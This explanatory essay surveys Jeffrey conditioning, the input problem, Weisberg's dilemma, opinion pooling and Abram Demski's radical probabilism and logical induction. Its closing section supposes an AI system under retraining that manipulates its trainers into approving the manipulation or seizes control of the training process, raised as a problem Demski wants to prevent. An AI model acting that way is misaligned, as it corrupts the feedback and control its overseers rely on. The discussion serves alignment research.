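Some responses to experience are clearly wrong. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will soon collapse, though none of their earlier beliefs support this. Jeffrey agreed that there are norms against such responses, but his rule does not include them. If the person's credence in a collapse jumps from .05 to .9, they still follow the rule as long as their credences conditional on a collapse and on no collapse stay the same.

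Rigidity holds trivially on a partition into single possible worlds, so every change of credence that raises nothing from zero counts as a Jeffrey update on some partition. A coarser partition also works if the credences of all the worlds in each cell have changed by the same factor. The rule therefore constrains a person only once something else has settled which partition the experience affects.

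### Weisberg's dilemma

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Jonathan Weisberg argues that the input problem is more serious than an omission. Holism is the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. Suppose a jelly bean looks red to someone, and their credence that it is red rises from .1 to .9. The odds go from 1:9 to 9:1, a Bayes factor of 81. If they had known beforehand that the light was tinted so that every bean would look red, the same experience should have had a Bayes factor of 1.

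Write R for "the bean is red" and T for "the light is tinted". Field's proposal assigns the look a factor of 81 in both cases, so it commutes but violates holism. If the factor instead depends on background beliefs, the updates no longer commute. A person who learns T first keeps a credence of .1 in R when they look. A person who looks first raises their credence in R to .9. Learning T should then bring it back to .1, but under Jeffrey's rule it cannot.

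1. Before the look, the colour of the bean and the lighting are independent, so P(T | R) = P(T | not-R).
2. The look changes the credences over R and not-R. By rigidity, Q(T | R) = P(T | R) and Q(T | not-R) = P(T | not-R).
3. Therefore Q(T | R) = Q(T | not-R). The colour and the lighting are still independent, so learning T leaves the credence in R at .9.

Conditionalizing on "the bean is red" has the same flaw, because nothing a person later learns about the light alone can undercut their first impression.

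Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. As with the tinted candle, the look is evidence about the light as well as the colour, so the partition must include both. The table uses such a partition, with illustrative numbers, for someone whose prior credence in tinted light is .1.

| Bean and light | Before the look | Likelihood of the look | After the look | After news of the tint |
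|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal | .09 | 81 | .45 | 0 |
| Not red, normal | .81 | 1 | .05 | 0 |
| Red, tinted | .01 | 81 | .05 | .10 |
| Not red, tinted | .09 | 81 | .45 | .90 |

After the look, the credence that the bean is red and the credence that the light is tinted are both .50. Learning that the light is tinted then returns the credence in red to .10, and it also ends at .10 if the person learns about the tint first. The updates commute because the four likelihoods are fixed. Yet the Bayes factor for "red" still depends on background beliefs, as holism requires. It is 81 for someone certain that the light is normal, 9 for the person in the table, and 1 for someone certain that the light is tinted.

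So the dilemma arises only on the coarser partition. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that such cases threaten Jeffrey's rule. But the larger partition helps only if it includes the source of error before the person looks. A person can allow for tinted light, and perhaps for drugs, but not for every way a look might mislead them. Wagner's reply therefore answers the charge of inconsistency but does not solve the input problem.

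In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and changes the rule instead. He imagines Sabeen, who sees what looks like a red cube and then notices a trick light that can make objects appear any colour. On his account, the evidence her experience gives her depends on the background theory. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if the lighting is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour.

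Sabeen begins with a credence of .9 that the lighting is normal and .1 that it is a trick, and thinks the cube equally likely to be red or green. If she updates separately under each theory of the lighting and keeps the theories at .9 and .1, her credence in red becomes (.9 × 1) + (.1 × .5) = .95. When she discovers the trick light, her credence in red returns to .5. She should not conditionalize on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", because that would rule out a green cube in normal light and so raise her credence in trick lighting from .10 to .18, although the experience gave her no reason to suspect a trick.

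She would get the same numbers by conditionalizing on "the cube appears red", if a trick light is equally likely to make it appear red or green. Gallow objects that the same problem arises for this proposition, because she might later learn that someone had given her a drug that made her misjudge appearances. The objection is weaker against Schwarz's robot, whose tags record that a signal arrived, not how anything appears. Gallow's own account also allows something to be exempt from revision, namely the relation an experience supplies between theories and evidence.

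A more drastic response is to give up rigidity. Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) generalizes conditionalization to cases in which a person learns that E is true and also changes their view of what makes it true. In these cases, one experience can change both the credence in E and the credences conditional on E. For example, someone may learn that a jelly bean is green by seeing its particular shade.

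### Merging opinions

The same dispute arises when the uncertain evidence is another person's opinion. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, argues that on the usual understanding of compromise, someone who compromises with equally competent people in turn will reach a conclusion that depends on the order. Suppose a person with a credence of .4 splits the difference with someone at .8 and then with someone at .2. They move to .6 and then back to .4. In the opposite order, they move to .3 and then to .55. The results differ because the last person always gets half the weight. Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, notes that averaging with fixed weights cannot commute.

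Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, ask which way of merging opinions makes the order of evidence irrelevant. For example, a reader might be 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, while an equally well-informed columnist says 80%. The reader first merges the two numbers, then revises their other credences by Jeffrey's rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that the reader should conditionalize on the columnist's opinion if possible, but the reader may never have considered how likely the columnist was to hold it.

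Splitting the difference gives 60%. Multiplying the odds gives 2/3 × 4, or 8:3, which is about 73%. Now suppose a second columnist gives 60% to a candidate in a different race. The reader puts that candidate's chances at 50% and thinks they are linked to the first candidate's. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, multiplying the odds takes the reader to 76% for the first candidate and 72% for the second, whichever column they read first. If the reader splits the difference each time, the second candidate ends at 59% in one order and 63% in the other.

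Multiplication is the same operation as Field's update, with the columnist's odds in place of β. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that we can therefore think of the senses as an adviser whose opinion has to be merged with the person's own. They prove that multiplication is the only rule that always commutes when followed by Jeffrey's rule, provided that it meets these conditions:

- The merged credence depends only on the two credences, and not on what they are about or what evidence lies behind them.
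- If the other person is at 50%, a higher credence of one's own gives a higher merged credence.
- Two credences of 50% merge to 50%.
- A gradual change in one credence never makes the merged credence jump.
- Swapping the two credences makes no difference.

The last condition excludes the rule of never changing one's mind, which also commutes. The condition is unsuitable when one person knows more than the other, and Pettigrew and Weisberg restrict their argument to equals.

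The third condition is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and two doctors who know nothing else about a patient both say 1%. Multiplication combines their estimates into about 0.01%, although neither doctor has any evidence against the disease. If independent tests had instead brought each doctor to 50%, each doctor's evidence would favour the disease by 99:1, and together they should be 99% confident. Multiplication leaves them at 50%. The formula treats 50% as having no opinion, which is reasonable for an election with two evenly matched candidates but not for a rare disease.

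## What does Abram Demski's radical probabilism add for agents that keep thinking?

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both describe how to respond to outside information, such as a glimpse of cloth or a neighbour's report. Abram Demski wants a theory that also covers agents whose beliefs change because they have thought for longer. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues that Jeffrey's philosophy of the same name provides most of such a theory.

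Radical probabilism is the view that rational belief needs no certain evidence and that rational change of belief need not follow conditionalization. Jeffrey called the opposing view dogmatic probabilism. Its adherents hold that every rational change of belief is a conditionalization on something learned for certain. Demski breaks dogmatic probabilism down into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent can have different credences at different times.
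2. At any one time, its credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give it reason to change its credences.
4. Once it observes something, it gives that thing a credence of 1.
5. Observing A does not change its credences conditional on A, which is rigidity.

The last two assumptions together give conditionalization, and the third excludes every other kind of change.

Jeffrey keeps only the first two assumptions. His own rule still relies on a form of rigidity, but he regarded the rule as one permissible way to update, not a requirement. Demski calls a non-rigid change of belief a fluid update.

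The Dutch book argument for rigidity needs a bookmaker who can foresee the agent's update. Demski thinks a bookmaker should not know more than the agent, so by that standard the argument applies only to agents who can foresee the update too. Someone might plan to believe they were hallucinating if a flying saucer landed in their garden, and that plan should be rigid. But few people know what they would think if they saw a convincing proof that P = NP, a mathematical claim that most experts believe is false. They would have to consider it carefully, and their update could be fluid.

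### Changing one's mind without observing anything

In an imagined dialogue with Jeffrey, Demski objects that radical probabilism doesn't look useful to somebody designing an AI system. The designer has to choose some formula for updating, a formula makes updates predictable, and predictable updates should be rigid. Demski's Jeffrey can only reply that epistemology may give good advice without supplying a formula.

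Demski's own reply appeals to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, because one hasn't yet done the reasoning. An agent can know its update rule perfectly and still be unable to predict its next credence, because the only way to find out is to run the computation.

For example, about one in 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime. An agent that picks such a number at random might therefore start with a credence of 1/230 that it is prime, then run a quick test and become almost certain that it is, without observing anything new about the world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this change, because arithmetic already settles whether the number is prime, and coherent credences give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Logical uncertainty is therefore a reason to question the second assumption as well as the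 last three.

Demski is surprised that Jeffrey reached the same view without this motive, which makes the theory much more compelling. A person who changes their mind about a cloth might have hidden evidence that explains the change, but an agent that has just finished a calculation may have none.

### Beliefs must eventually settle

A single fluid update can change credences in almost any way, but it can't raise a credence from zero. Demski argues that betting arguments still constrain how credences change over time.

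One such constraint, convergence, requires an agent's credence in a proposition to settle down eventually. Suppose an agent's credence in X forever keeps falling below .4 and rising above .6. Whenever it is low, a bookmaker buys from the agent, for at most 40 cents, a bet that pays $1 if X is true. Whenever it is high, the bookmaker sells the bet back for at least 60 cents. The bookmaker gains at least 20 cents each cycle, so the agent's losses grow without limit.

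The bookmaker cannot be sure that the credence will rise again, and might lose the bet. A traditional Dutch book requires a guaranteed profit, so this argument is not one. The argument does count in logical induction, a later theory that rules out any pattern of beliefs from which a bookmaker can make unlimited money at limited risk. For the traditional setting, Demski refers to a different proof by Sandy Zabell, though he had not worked through its details.

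Conditionalization does not guarantee convergence. In Demski's example, an agent starts with credence 1/2 in each of two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads with probability 1/3, or that it lands heads with probability 2/3. The coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so if there have been d more heads than tails, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1. The difference between heads and tails wanders at random and returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the next flip moves the agent's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, so the credence never settles.

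Between these returns, the agent becomes extremely confident of one false hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 flips the difference averages about 80, which gives odds of about 10²⁴ to 1. The agent would predict better if it ignored the flips and kept its credences at 1/2, because its two hypotheses would then average to a fair coin.

A defender of conditionalization can reply that the agent needs a better prior. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), works for a coin with any fixed bias. Demski's counterexample is a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. Laplace's estimate swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The defender can add hypotheses that allow for such runs, but a critic can then look for another sequence on which the new prior fails.

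Demski does not know who would win this contest. He suspects that any prior that always converges will be either uncomputable or very poor at prediction. He also argues that an agent cannot rely on having the true hypothesis in its prior, because the world is bigger than the agent. Two players of rock-paper-scissors, for example, cannot both predict each other perfectly, because each would then choose the winning move and they cannot both win.

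The coin example depends on the two hypotheses being exactly equally wrong. If the coin landed heads with probability .500001, the agent would settle on 2/3, although this could take hundreds of billions of flips. When a commenter asked about this, Demski replied that he was more concerned about mathematics, where the problem does not need such a coincidence. As an agent learns which statements have proofs, its credence in an unproved statement can keep rising and falling significantly, and an adversary who chooses the order of the proofs can make this worse.

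### Trusting one's future beliefs

An agent's current credence must also equal its expectation of its future credence. Writing Pₙ for its credences now, Pₘ for its credences at a later time and Eₙ for its current expectation, the condition is:

Pₙ(X) = Eₙ[Pₘ(X)]

Suppose an agent has a credence of .6 in X today but expects its credence tomorrow to average .5. A bookmaker can exploit this as follows.

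1. Today, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if X is true.
2. The bookmaker also pays the agent 50 cents for a certificate. Tomorrow, the agent must pay the holder its new credence in X, in dollars.
3. Tomorrow, the bookmaker collects on the certificate and uses the money to buy back the bet at the agent's new price.

Whatever the new credence is, the two payments tomorrow cancel out, and the bookmaker keeps 10 cents. This argument applies to fluid updates because the bookmaker only needs to know what the agent expects, not how it will update. It assumes that the agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs and will bet on them. As one commenter objected, an agent that can influence its future beliefs might be able to cheat the bookmaker.

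A sequence of credences that meets this condition is called a martingale. By a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, but that probability is the agent's own. The agent with two hypotheses about a coin meets the condition and is certain that its credence will settle, because it gives no credence to the coin being fair. The theorem therefore does not rule out the failure that Demski describes. Only the stronger argument, with a bookmaker who risks some money, rules it out. When a commenter asked how a generalization of orthodox Bayesianism could guarantee more than the original, Demski conceded that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization".

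Demski also discusses a stronger condition, van Fraassen's reflection principle:

Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) = y) = y

An agent that satisfies the reflection principle would adopt its future credence now if it learned what that credence was. According to *Superconditioning* (2024), the principle matters mainly because it also applies when the agent has no proposition to condition on, which makes it suitable for fluid updates. Brian Skyrms proves the principle in his version of radical probabilism, provided that the agent gives nonzero credence to having that future credence.

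Logical induction uses a weaker principle, because the strict one fails for some statements about the agent's own beliefs. Let X be the statement "tomorrow my credence in X will be below .5". If the agent learns that its credence in X tomorrow will be .6, it can infer that X is false, so its credence in X should be 0, not the .6 that the strict principle requires.

Neither condition requires an agent to trust whatever it comes to believe. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that would rewrite someone's beliefs. A radical probabilist can refuse to defer to the resulting beliefs because they would not come from a reasoning process the person trusts. Demski acknowledged in the comments that this restriction was his interpretation and did not follow from the axioms. The theory does not specify which processes deserve trust.

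### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives a credence of 80% are true, and likewise for other credences. Suppose 90% of those claims are true instead. A bookmaker can then pay the agent 85 cents for each bet in which the agent owes $1 if the claim is true. The agent expects to gain 5 cents per bet but loses 5 cents on average. The bookmaker can lose on any particular bet, so this too is a Dutch book only by the standards of logical induction. Demski was unsure whether other versions of radical probabilism require calibration.

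Conditionalization does not ensure calibration if the prior excludes the truth. In the fair coin example, the agent spends most of its time predicting heads with a probability close to 1/3 or 2/3, when the true probability is 1/2. Calibrated predictions can also miss a simple pattern. In *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), Demski gives the sequence 010101…, for which predicting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every digit.

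### An algorithm for fluid updates

These constraints tell an agent which patterns of belief to avoid, but not what to believe next. Jeffrey offered no general method for that. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, treats credences as prices in a prediction market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of .7. In outline, it works like this:

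1. A theorem prover runs in the background and gradually establishes which sentences are true.
2. The algorithm works through a list of all possible traders, admitting more of them each day. A trader is a reasonably fast program that decides what to buy and sell at any given prices.
3. The algorithm gives each trader a budget, which limits how much it can lose.
4. It then searches for prices at which the traders, taken together, can make almost no profit from that day's trades. These prices are the new credences.

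No trader on the list can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Prices converge because one trader buys whenever a price falls below 40 cents and sells whenever it rises above 60, and would make unlimited money if the price kept swinging between those levels forever. Other traders correct miscalibrated prices in the same way, as long as enough of the questions eventually get answers.

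Logical induction therefore solves a problem that Jeffrey left open, but its guarantees apply only in the long run. Its credences can still be badly wrong on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

One commenter doubted that Dutch books contributed much to this result. The commenter argued that we can't decide which bookmakers count until we know what an agent could reasonably have worked out, and that it is fair to require agents to resist every fast trader only because we have an algorithm that can. Demski replied that the requirement came first and soon led to the algorithm, and that without the requirement, logical induction would have a list of attractive properties but no explanation of why they belong together. His reply is a good defence of Dutch books as a guide to research, but it does not show that every agent who fails the requirement is irrational.

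### Could the agent condition on its input instead?

The main objection in the comments is about where uncertain evidence comes from, since an AI system receives definite data even from an unreliable camera. A commenter suggested that the system should conditionalize on having received a message about A, as Schwarz's robot does with its signals, rather than on A itself.

Jeffrey denied that there is a clear line between a signal and its observation. The optic nerve is noisy, and the brain processes its output before the rest of the visual system receives it. The commenter answered that whatever machinery performs the update must have a boundary, and that if the message degrades after crossing it, the machinery is no longer performing a Bayesian update. Demski liked the idea of removing the boundary, but admitted that he had not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it.

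One of his two other replies is practical. An agent that conditionalizes on messages needs a model of everything that could have produced them, and the usual guarantees for such an agent assume that its hypotheses include the true explanation. The commenter thought that modelling one more noisy channel was only a little extra work, but accepted that the true explanation might be missing.

Demski's other reply, which he called his real crux, is that a logical inductor has no message to condition on. Its new credences are the prices at which the demands of all its traders balance. More than one set of prices may balance them, so even a complete list of the demands would not determine the update. Someone could describe the result as virtual evidence, but only by working out the likelihoods from the new credences. The commenter agreed that this case was different.

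For cameras, alarms and telephone calls, conditionalizing on the message is a reasonable alternative, and Demski said that such examples were only illustrations. That leaves the case for fluid updates depending on agents that have to reason with limited computing power. The dogmatic probabilist in Demski's dialogue still hopes for a fully Bayesian account of logical uncertainty but cannot supply one.

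The dialogue also describes how virtual evidence could be used to train AI systems. If a system cannot cleanly separate observations from its other beliefs, a teacher might as well enter virtual evidence about any proposition, including abstract ones about how to think through a problem. For example, the teacher could enter a likelihood ratio of 3:1 in favour of a method of reasoning without claiming certainty about it. Demski suggests that this could matter for AI safety, because standard Bayesian models have no easy way to represent such feedback.

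### Demski's later essays

Two days after *Radical Probabilism*, Demski published *The Bayesian Tyrant* (2020), a parable about a king who sets up a betting market to advise him. One trader profits just by keeping calibration records. He notices, for instance, that events the market prices at 90% happen only 85% of the time. The king thinks this adds no information, so he orders all traders to register their probabilities and update them by conditionalization. Most leave. The trader keeps profiting by using odds the excluded gamblers compile in secret, and eventually they overthrow the king.

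The parable introduces a compromise that the earlier essay lacked, though a parable is not evidence. An agent can distribute credence among its hypotheses by conditionalization, so that each gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted events, while the hypotheses can change their predictions in any way. Demski sees no reason to expect the hypotheses that conditionalize to win, because a hypothesis that improves its predictions by further computation can outperform one that responds only to observations.

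*Reflective Bayesianism* asks what someone would have to believe to approve of always updating by conditionalization. They might believe that their prior is the best possible, that thinking alone never provides information, or that one of their hypotheses is true or at least better than all the others. Demski argues that an agent can conditionalize without believing any of these, and may then have reason to stop. The agent with the coin could prefer to settle at 1/2 or, better still, to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. An agent that needs the factors of a large number could prefer a factoring program's output to its own credences.

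This argument is gentler than the one in *Radical Probabilism* because it starts from the Bayesian's own standards. A commenter objected that removing assumptions does not by itself improve updates, and that the benefits came from logical induction. Demski agreed, and described radical probabilism as a way to lead people towards logical induction, which is harder to explain.

In February 2025, Demski proposed dropping the sharp distinction between predictions and evidence, and calling both "judgements". In a betting market, the official who settles a bet is equivalent to a trader with unlimited money who will buy or sell at the final price. That trader represents evidence that is certain. Other traders can push a price part of the way, as virtual evidence does, and can lose money if the rest of the market later disagrees. Demski's example is philosophical intuition, which we use to test theories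 but also revise in light of those theories. The proposal partly answers the input problem, since a source of evidence that keeps losing money will lose its influence. But the market can only correct a source if something more reliable eventually settles the question, and in philosophy that may never happen.

*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) returns to the problem of the psychedelic pill. Demski now says even the weaker form of self-trust in logical induction is unrealistic for people, who forget things and get tired or drunk. For example, nobody should defer to the opinion they will have a year from now about what they ate for lunch yesterday. He proposes that agents trust their future beliefs only to the extent that they expect to reach them by legitimate reasoning.

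Demski applies this to an AI system that people keep retraining. If the system fully trusts its future beliefs and expects its trainers to conclude that it should have shut down today, it will shut down today. This trust is useful, but if the system could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, it would trust that approval too. Demski therefore wants it to discount any feedback it gets by manipulating people or seizing control of the training process.

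Demski lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy, including valid logic, resistance to Dutch books, simple assumptions and having no motive to reach a particular conclusion, but he doesn't define legitimacy. He suspects that no simple theory will capture all these features, and hopes that an AI system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could work with people to improve it. One commenter doubted this, arguing that people have conflicting ideas of what counts as legitimate and could reach very different conclusions by following them.
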